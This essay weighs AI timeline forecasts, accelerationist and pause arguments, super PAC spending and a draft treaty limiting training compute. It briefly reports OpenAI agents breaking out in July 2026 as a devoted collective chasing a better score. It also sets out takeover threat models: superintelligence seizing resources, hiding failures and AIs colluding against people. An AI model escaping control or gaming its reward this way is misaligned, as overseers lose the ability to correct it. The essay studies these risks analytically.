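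By August, AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70–90%, and Kokotajlo favoured 75%. Some of the increase is probably because they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the very inaccurate one for SWE-bench, so the two figures don't show that progress sped up.

The scenario did worse on politics. Its authors see no sign that China has merged its AI companies, which it does in the story in mid-2026. Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones in August, close to the six months in the story. (An earlier copy of the August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gave four months, so the estimate is imprecise.) But the leading American companies were closer together than predicted, with leads of zero to two months at the start of 2026 instead of three to nine. In the story, the American company OpenBrain is afraid to stop because of its Chinese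 rival, DeepCent. But with American companies this close, a real American laboratory that stopped in 2026 would have fallen behind another American laboratory first, and the US government could regulate both without a treaty.

Kokotajlo has moved his own dates both later and earlier. He now forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. At the beginning of 2026 his median was late 2029, and newspapers reported the delay under headlines such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In April he moved it to mid-2028, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave the reasons. In August the group moved its dates slightly earlier again. Lifland, whose median was in the early 2030s in February, has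 also moved earlier. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster in the group, gives a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. By late November AI Futures Project had published no newer forecast.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The forecasters first relied on time horizons. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, such as 80%. *AI 2027* cites METR's finding that the horizon for coding tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that.

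This is hard to turn into a date because nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to replace a company's engineers, or whether any would be, and longer horizons are harder to measure. Forecasters also disagree about whether the doubling time is shrinking. Suppose a model can do tasks that take a person one hour, and its horizon doubles every four months. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings, or 44 months. If each doubling is instead 10% shorter than the one before, the model reaches 2,000 hours in about 27 months, and its horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

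In August 2026 the group gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The simplest version of this forecast assumes that uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo puts present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The added part must then grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, which is 21 months and leads to May 2028. Other inputs give quite different dates:

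| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 10 months | Early 2030 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The first row is based on Anthropic employees' own estimates, taken at face value. These averaged 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, compared with 1.25 seven months earlier. The part above 1 therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters use a doubling time of 3.5 months instead, because the newest model was above Anthropic's long-term trend. But the growth between the two figures is uncertain, because the earlier one is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

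The last row starts from the low end of a METR study that found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an earlier METR experiment with tools from early 2025, AI slowed open-source developers down, although they believed it had sped them up. That result is a good reason to distrust surveys of employees, but it comes from much weaker models.

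A third method extrapolates the leading company's revenue. Kokotajlo finds it striking that all three methods give similar dates. But the same few people chose the inputs for each method, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured dates they already believed in. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts.

Even a reliable figure for coding would overstate the effect on research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated a 1.7-fold uplift for all labour in AI research and development, and researchers who work faster still have to wait for experiments to run. *AI 2027* had predicted that AI would multiply overall progress in algorithms by 1.9 by the end of 2026. Its authors have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so their figure for the end of 2025 is about the same as the scenario's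 starting level. On the other side, Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments, on tasks with checkable answers. In the scenario, research taste limits OpenBrain's progress after it has automated coding.

Google's leaders describe the loop as already under way. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, told the Financial Times in an interview published on 30 November that recursive self-improvement had helped speed up the company's model development, according to Mint (2026). He also said that people would keep overseeing the process, citing concerns about loss of control, as Mathur (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. Neither report gives a measurement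 of the effect, which matters because a company could truthfully say that its models help build their successors whether its progress multiplier was 1.2 or 3. Google was regaining ground on OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, so it had a commercial reason to talk about its acceleration.

### Why forecasts differ by decades

Many forecasters mean different things by "AGI." AI Futures Project uses the word for AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of intellectual work, which is much more than an automated coder can do. In *AI 2027*, the step from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes nine months, and Lifland's median for it in February 2026 was about two years. For people who expect such a quick succession, the choice of definition changes the forecast date by a few years at most, but for people who expect the later steps to take decades, it can change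 the date by decades.

Including physical work widens the range of forecasts further, and so does the wording of the question. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and asked them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first. Respondents perhaps pictured a list of abilities when asked about tasks, and a world in which a machine replaces the last surgeon when asked about occupations. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before, which suggests that researchers' expectations were not very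 settled.

Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still give different dates for AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Lifland and Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, who disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo also still give different dates, although they use the same definitions and model. When a reader of the August post pointed this out, one of the forecasters agreed that it was somewhat concerning.

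### The same date, different conclusions

Kokotajlo expects automated coding within about two years and wants to slow the race. In July 2026 he and five colleagues published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown. His co-author Thomas Larsen said that development would then take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Plan A is a proposal, not a prediction, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, so the later year in its title doesn't mean that he and his colleagues have changed their minds about what AI could do by then.

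Others draw different conclusions from short timelines. MIRI wants a halt because it doubts that the same research done more slowly would end well. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, thought AGI by 2027 was plausible and argued for an American national effort to build it first. People who expect longer timelines also disagree about what to do. Mechanize expects AGI to take longer and wants to speed it up, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think AI will spread through the economy over decades, recommend gradual adaptation.

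These people differ mainly about what could be done in the time available. Someone who thinks alignment needs twenty years of work and coding automation is two years away has good reason to want a halt. Someone with the same estimates who expects China to break any agreement may prefer to race, while someone who trusts inspectors may prefer to pace development. The date still affects which plans are practical. If AI automates coding in 2028, a treaty that takes five years to negotiate will come too late to affect that step, so people who expect that date need measures that governments or companies could adopt almost immediately.

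The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. They therefore can't support the claim, made by some people, that short timelines prove nobody can stop the race. The model behind the forecasts can also estimate how limits on computing power would affect the pace.

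## The case for speed: effective accelerationism and its political allies

Many of the people who want AI to go faster take their arguments from effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The movement began on Twitter. In May 2022 a user who called himself Beff Jezos introduced it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist. In a conversation with the investor Marc Andreessen, which diyhpl.us (2023) transcribed, he recalled meeting a few other users in Twitter's audio chatrooms, where they bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruism. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about AI. The name e/acc parodies theirs.)

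In July 2022 Jezos and bayeslord, another anonymous user, set out their views in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from dissipative adaptation, a theory in physics that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and help it persist and multiply. They see life, intelligence and capitalism as successive results of this process, and they want to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding it up. They say they have no particular loyalty to biological life, and they expect intelligence to move beyond biology as it spreads into space.

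Even if the physics is right, it doesn't establish what anyone should do. A reader commenting on the post imagines a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe has a use for the nutrients in her body. Jezos could answer that growth is good for people, but that argument depends entirely on the benefits to people and doesn't need the physics.

Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, more or less took that route. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) puts Jezos and bayeslord at the top of his list of "patron saints", but says that technology serves people, who will always be its masters. He also denies that his philosophy is political or utopian. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disagrees on both counts. Between them, the two texts make four arguments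 that need separate answers: delay costs lives, markets correct mistakes better than regulators do, central control is the greater danger, and nobody can stop progress anyway.

### Lives lost to delay

Andreessen calls the deaths that faster AI development would have prevented "a form of murder", but does not estimate how many there would be. Nick Bostrom makes a stronger version of the argument, with numbers, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He is an unexpected ally, since he co-wrote the 2013 model of an AI race and did much to make AI risk a subject of academic study. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including old age.

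Suppose that people have 40 years left on average. Suppose also that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. They would then live for about 1/0.0007, or 1,400, years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, launching now beats never launching when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which simplifies to *x* < 97%.

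If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would still be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

But very few people propose never launching. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who want a global ban, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. So he also asks how long it is worth waiting for safety research to reduce the risk. On his figures, each person has a 1-in-40 chance of dying in any year before the launch. If launching today carries a 20% risk, waiting a year lengthens the average life only if it brings the risk below about 18%. If the risk today is under about 2.4%, even removing it completely wouldn't justify waiting a year.

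A rate of 1 in 40 is too high for a short delay, though. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die in a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. (People have 40 years left on average, but most of the deaths come late in that period.) At 20% risk, a year's wait therefore has to lower the risk by only a little over half a percentage point to be worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that cures would reach everyone on the day of the launch, and any lag would further reduce the loss from waiting. The argument does show that delay loses lives, but waiting is still worthwhile if a year of safety research achieves even a modest amount. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong, according to The Indian Express. Someone who expects that research to achieve nothing should prefer to launch, unless the risk is high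 enough to rule out launching at all.

In Bostrom's results, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow. Launching early makes sense if safety research progresses very quickly, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

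This is an argument against slowing down today, but it depends on somebody stopping at the end, when stopping is hardest. In the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI chose to wait. A plan to hurry first and pause later needs some way to make the pause happen, and a company that has hurried will probably have a rival close behind.

### How much risk is growth worth?

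Accelerationists also promise wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for it. He supposes that AI raises people's consumption by 10% a year and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. He says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption in every year to come, but also adds a 1% risk of losing each of those years. Society should therefore stop using AI when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption. In the United States it is worth about 6 times as much, since a person consumes about $40,000 a year and a year of life is typically valued at $250,000.

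As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and an extra year of life matters more. How quickly this happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the value of a year of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption. For that value to rise from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of extinction during those years is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or 33%.

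If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1 times consumption, where *c* is consumption relative to today's level. This value reaches 10, the point at which society should stop using the AI, once consumption has grown by 57%. Society then uses the AI for only four and a half years and accepts a total risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society should stop when a year of life is worth 5 times consumption. It is already worth 6 times consumption, so society should never start, whichever of these values γ has.

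In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the moment of adoption, and lets AI lengthen lives as well as raise incomes. He also includes an extreme case, a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite at once. The largest acceptable risks of extinction are:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
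| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good a year of life can be, however much a person consumes. Infinite wealth is then worth only slightly more than fast growth. The ceiling doesn't limit the value of extra years, so halving the death rate (which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200 in the model) does far more to justify risking extinction. If γ is 2 or more, the abundance and falling prices that take up much of Andreessen's manifesto justify very little of that risk, and the case for taking it depends almost entirely on medicine.

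Jones also finds that poor people should accept larger gambles than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Bostrom adds that the old and the sick should too. Accelerationists can fairly say that when comfortable people in rich countries call for patience, other people bear most of the harm from waiting.

### People alive now and people to come

Bostrom's paper counts only the people alive today, since people who are never conceived lose nothing. On that view, delaying AGI can deprive living people of a cure, while extinction kills about eight billion people, nearly all of whom would die within a century anyway.

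If future people count too, extinction also prevents every later generation from existing, while a delay takes almost nothing from them. For example, if humanity could otherwise last a million years, a century's delay uses up 0.01% of that time, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.01 percentage points. Bostrom acknowledges that his 2003 work found that very long delays could be best on this view. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he warned that it leaves out important factors needed to decide what is best overall.

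In Jones's second model, giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and a singularity, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves it, because every later generation would also live longer. This result depends on the choice being now or never. If people could have the same long lives twenty years later at a lower risk, concern for future generations would favour waiting. Jones says it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further and apply his calculations then. Houlden (2024) added pauses to Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*. A correction in August 2025 reported that a coding error had hidden some cases in which a pause is optimal.

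Jones and Bostrom both average over people, so a 10% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 10% of people. Jones concedes that many people don't see these as equal. Almost nobody would accept killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years, yet it would raise the average remaining life from 40 years to 42.

The average does not account for consent. A heart patient decides for herself whether to have surgery, while AI developers are taking a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who calls accelerationism "abhorrent", complains that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone else over whether Häggström lives to 65. He wrote this early in 2026, before Amodei called for a slowdown, and he counted both Amodei and Bostrom as accelerationists. An accelerationist can reply that people who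 will die waiting for a cure haven't agreed to the delay either. That is true, so consent doesn't settle how fast to go, but it is a reason against letting a few companies decide, whether they would speed up or slow down.

### Markets, central control and inevitability

Andreessen supports his claim about markets with the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can collect the knowledge an economy needs, because it is scattered among millions of people. A seller who makes a mistake loses customers, and either learns or goes out of business. Jezos and bayeslord add a theorem from biology that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary. They argue that regulation slows improvement by reducing variety.

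For most products this is a good argument. Regulators work from crude models, and excessive caution can do lasting harm. Andreessen's example is nuclear power, which he thinks would have replaced dirtier energy if not for the precautionary principle (roughly, the rule that a new technology must be proved safe before it is used).

But markets and evolution improve things by letting some attempts fail while the rest carry on. If a single failure can destroy everyone, a greater variety of attempts increases the danger. If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing such a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. Companies also don't bear all the losses they cause. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture only about 2% of the value of their inventions as proof that innovation mostly benefits others. By the same reasoning, a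 company that causes a catastrophe bears only a tiny part of the loss.

Accelerationists can answer that most AI failures will be small enough to learn from, as the July break-in was, and that competing AIs could keep one another in check. This answer may well hold for fraud and cyberattacks, but it is much less reassuring about a system that can hide its failures until it is too powerful to correct.

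Their argument about central control is harder to dismiss. An authority strong enough to stop every AI project in the world would be dangerous if the wrong people ran it, and Jezos and bayeslord point out that a hierarchy can't withstand corruption at the top. Even the happier ending of *AI 2027* leaves a small committee in charge of the future. But going faster doesn't keep power spread out. If training a leading model costs tens of billions of dollars and AI speeds up its own development, an unrestrained race could easily end with one company far ahead of the rest. The worry also applies much more to a single government project than to a rule requiring each company to let outside inspectors see what it is doing.

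The claim that nobody can stop progress conflicts with the claim that a slowdown would cost lives, because it implies that a slowdown is impossible. Andreessen doesn't really believe that progress is unstoppable, since he says that bad ideas "effectively outlawed" nuclear fission and laments that the United States never built the 1,000 reactors President Nixon called for in 1973. A more defensible version is that one country can't stop progress while others continue, but that depends on what the other countries would do and whether anyone could check what they were doing.

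### From manifesto to super PAC

Some of the people who promote these ideas also finance election campaigns. Andreessen's firm and the investor Joe Lonsdale are main donors to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Lonsdale has interviewed Verdon and praised e/acc as an antidote to "doomer movements".

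Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to figures the committee gave NOTUS. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The network has one arm for Democrats, one for Republicans, and a non-profit that can run advertisements about issues without disclosing its donors. Its model was Fairshake, through which the cryptocurrency industry spent heavily in 2024 to reward friends in both parties and punish opponents.

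The network wants a national framework for AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* explains that its main dispute with its opponents is over preemption, meaning whether a federal law should override state AI laws. A start-up would find one set of rules cheaper to follow than fifty. But if Congress overrides the states' laws and replaces them with only weak rules, there will be less regulation.

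Preemption is also an awkward demand for accelerationists. Jezos and bayeslord praise variety and want governments with different rules to compete for members, and fifty states with their own AI laws come closer to that than one federal law does. The best reply is probably that a company sells an AI model everywhere, so it may have to design the model for the strictest state, in which case that state's experiment would set the rules for the whole country.

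Public First, on the other side, supports stricter regulation and has received money from Anthropic. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, opposes industry-backed candidates. The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. He lost the Democratic primary in June. OpenAI's employees then protested so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million.

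### Slowing down and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei called for slower progress on 12 September 2026. Four days later, Leading the Future announced a $2 million advertising campaign for Republican Senate candidates, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The network's strategist, Zac Moffatt, spoke of leading the world in AI by "embracing innovation". Altman's company was divided, since Altman was endorsing restraint while its president was one of the network's largest donors.

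Accelerationists already had an objection to calls like Amodei's. Andreessen's manifesto lists regulatory capture among its enemies, along with monopolies and cartels. Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, typically by supporting requirements that established companies can afford and newcomers can't. Two of Amodei's proposals give the charge some substance because they could protect Anthropic's lead. He wants leading companies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, with the government's help where the law is now an obstacle. He also wants a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a cheap model on the outputs of an expensive one. Makers of cheap open-weight models would have particular reason to object to that crackdown.

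A company can gain from a good rule, though, so whom the rule would burden matters more than why the company supports it. A limit that applies only above a very large amount of computing power would restrain Anthropic but almost no start-ups, while a licence required of every developer would burden start-ups too, as the critics fear. Leading the Future is open to the same suspicion of shaping rules for its backers' benefit, because its donors have large investments in AI and would profit from light regulation.

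### The midterm elections

In November the Democrats won control of Congress, helped by anger over AI data centres, according to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. NDTV Profit gives the two networks' results, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
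| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future's success rate is less impressive than it looks, because many of its candidates had safe seats. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and she lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including some backed by Public First (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Because Democrats did so well that year, these losses are weak evidence of whether AI money helped or hurt. Both networks had also largely stayed out of the general election (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

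Voters' opinions are clearer evidence that accelerationists are losing the public argument. NDTV Profit cites an exit poll in which two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Campaign spending didn't reliably win politicians' agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed.

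The incoming House includes Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado. Passing a federal law will still be difficult for them. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," said Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future. His own side needs those votes too, because overriding state laws also takes an act of Congress. If neither side can get 60 votes, companies will face no new federal rules but will still have to obey the laws of California, Colorado and New York.

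## The case for a halt: from the 2023 pause letter to a proposed treaty

In March 2023, three and a half years before Amodei called for slower progress, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on every AI laboratory to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute is a non-profit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. More than 1,100 people signed at first, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Fortune (2023). The count later passed 31,000.

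The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not affect other AI research or products already on the market, so the letter asked for less than people often assume. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. OpenAI had written that leading developers might at some point need to limit the growth of the computing power they used, and the letter said that point had come.

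No leading laboratory paused, and Musk launched a competitor, xAI, the same year. The letter also gave no way to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4", so even laboratories willing to pause could have disagreed about which systems it covered.

### What would anyone do with the time?

Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense", because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can learn a great deal from them.

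This is a strong objection as far as technical research is concerned. A pause mainly gives researchers extra time with the models that exist when it begins. If the laboratories had stopped at GPT-4 for six months, they would probably have built the first capable agents about six months later, and would have had no more time to study them.

But the letter had also proposed work that didn't depend on better models. It called on laboratories and outside experts to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. It also called on governments to set up regulators, track large pools of computing power and make companies liable for harm. In September 2026 Amodei himself proposed common safety standards and outside evaluators inside every frontier company, which is close to what the letter had requested. If companies had started on this in 2023, they might have had a working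 system by the time OpenAI's agents broke out in July 2026. But six months would have been very little time to create a regulator, and politicians might not have acted on dangers that nobody could yet demonstrate.

Amodei's reasoning could also postpone a halt indefinitely, because the next, more capable model will always be more informative. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, is mostly a draft treaty. They argue that a halt has to come early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Delay also makes a halt harder to police. Chips spread to more places, and once a model can do AI research, inspectors have to watch what people use it for as well as what they train.

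If a pause comes too early and achieves nothing, people may refuse the next one. This worry was reasonable in 2023, but it is weaker now that Amodei, the best-known critic of the earlier pause, says an extra year or two could be put to good use.

Amodei still opposes a halt. In his second essay on pacing, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined. A yes would mean that he and the people who want a halt disagree mainly about enforcement, while a no would mean that they disagree about whether anyone can build superintelligence safely. Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Amodei would know.

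### From six months to a prohibition

In October 2025 the institute asked for something much larger. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both of the following:

1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. He has a point, since drug companies also have to show that a product is safe before they sell it, but they need only a regulator's approval. The statement doesn't say who would decide that scientists agree or that the public has consented, and a stubborn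 minority of scientists might be enough to prevent a consensus, so in practice it asks for a ban with no end date.

The signatories cover an unusually wide political range, from Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon to Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. They also include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists who developed modern AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Later totals conflict. The statement's own website showed 71,390 signatures in late July 2026, and the institute's list of open letters showed 134,015 about a week later. The two sites probably count differently or one of them was out of date, since the number is unlikely to have nearly doubled in a week.

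The institute says the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. The campaigners Leahy and Gabe describe why that might matter. They have met many people who would like progress towards AGI to stop but ask in public for something milder because they think a halt is infeasible. Hearing each other ask for milder things makes a halt look even less feasible. In a stag hunt, where each side will pause only if it expects the other to, a public list of supporters could change behaviour without changing anyone's opinion of the danger. However, few of the heads of companies and governments who would have to reassure each other are on the list.

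### If anyone builds it, everyone dies

The most complete argument for a halt comes from MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025. It claims that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and present understanding would kill everyone. The argument has roughly six premises:

1. Developers don't choose an AI's goals directly, and nobody can read those goals from the model's internal numbers or write in different ones.
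2. Training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks makes it pursue goals persistently.
3. Its goals will differ from what the developers intended. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that contain almost none.
4. For nearly any such goal, a superintelligence would do better if it took the resources people live on, and if nobody could switch it off or build a rival.
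5. It would be able to defeat humanity.
6. Developers can't get there by trial and error. Safe behaviour in weaker systems doesn't guarantee it in a superintelligence, and nobody would survive to correct the first serious failure.

Amodei mainly attacks the second premise and what follows from it. He has said that pessimists rely on a hidden assumption that an AI will be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". A commenter in the forum discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* replies that pessimists argue for this at length rather than assume it. Amodei's account of the July break-in is also in slight tension with his criticism, because he describes OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The incident gives some support to the second and third premises, but it is much weaker evidence for the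 fourth, because the agents were pursuing a better score, which is close to what their training had rewarded.

Accelerationists who expect competing AIs to keep one another in check reject the fifth premise. Their argument fails if the AIs find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people, as happens in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades, have reason to reject the sixth premise, because slow change would give people many chances to learn from smaller failures.

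Laboratories that hope to automate alignment research also reject the sixth premise. OpenAI has disbanded its team for this work, but Anthropic continues it. Scher and his co-authors answer that early systems may be too weak to solve alignment and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it. They concede that the plan might work if companies were much more cautious.

People who want a halt and people who want to slow down disagree mainly about the sixth premise, because slower progress makes the outcome safer only if developers learn from working on each model how to control the next.

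A reader can support a halt without finding the book convincing. Someone who gives each of the six premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should put the chance that all six are true at 0.8⁶, or 26%. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

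Whether a 10% risk of extinction justifies a halt depends on how long the halt lasts. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, about as many as occur worldwide in 13 years. Suppose, as Bostrom's calculation does, that superintelligence would otherwise prevent nearly all deaths and that only people alive today count. A halt of much more than 13 years would then lose more lives than it saved, even if it removed the risk completely. MIRI's team has decades in mind, so to defend its proposal it must put the risk higher, count future generations, or doubt that superintelligence would prevent so many deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem because they think disaster is close to certain.

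### How the draft treaty would work

The treaty that Scher and his co-authors propose would put the United States and China in charge. The two would form an Executive Council, could add other countries to it, and could each veto its decisions. A technical body under the council would run the system day to day.

Because nobody can tell in advance what a model will be able to do, the treaty limits the amount of computation in a training run instead:

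| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers must hand over their code and data for review, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could allow larger runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

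Governments need to know where the chips are to enforce the limits. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would move these clusters into declared facilities, or declare the facilities they are already in, and update its register of them at least every 90 days. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an owner below the 16-chip limit could do small projects, but a prohibited one would be very slow.

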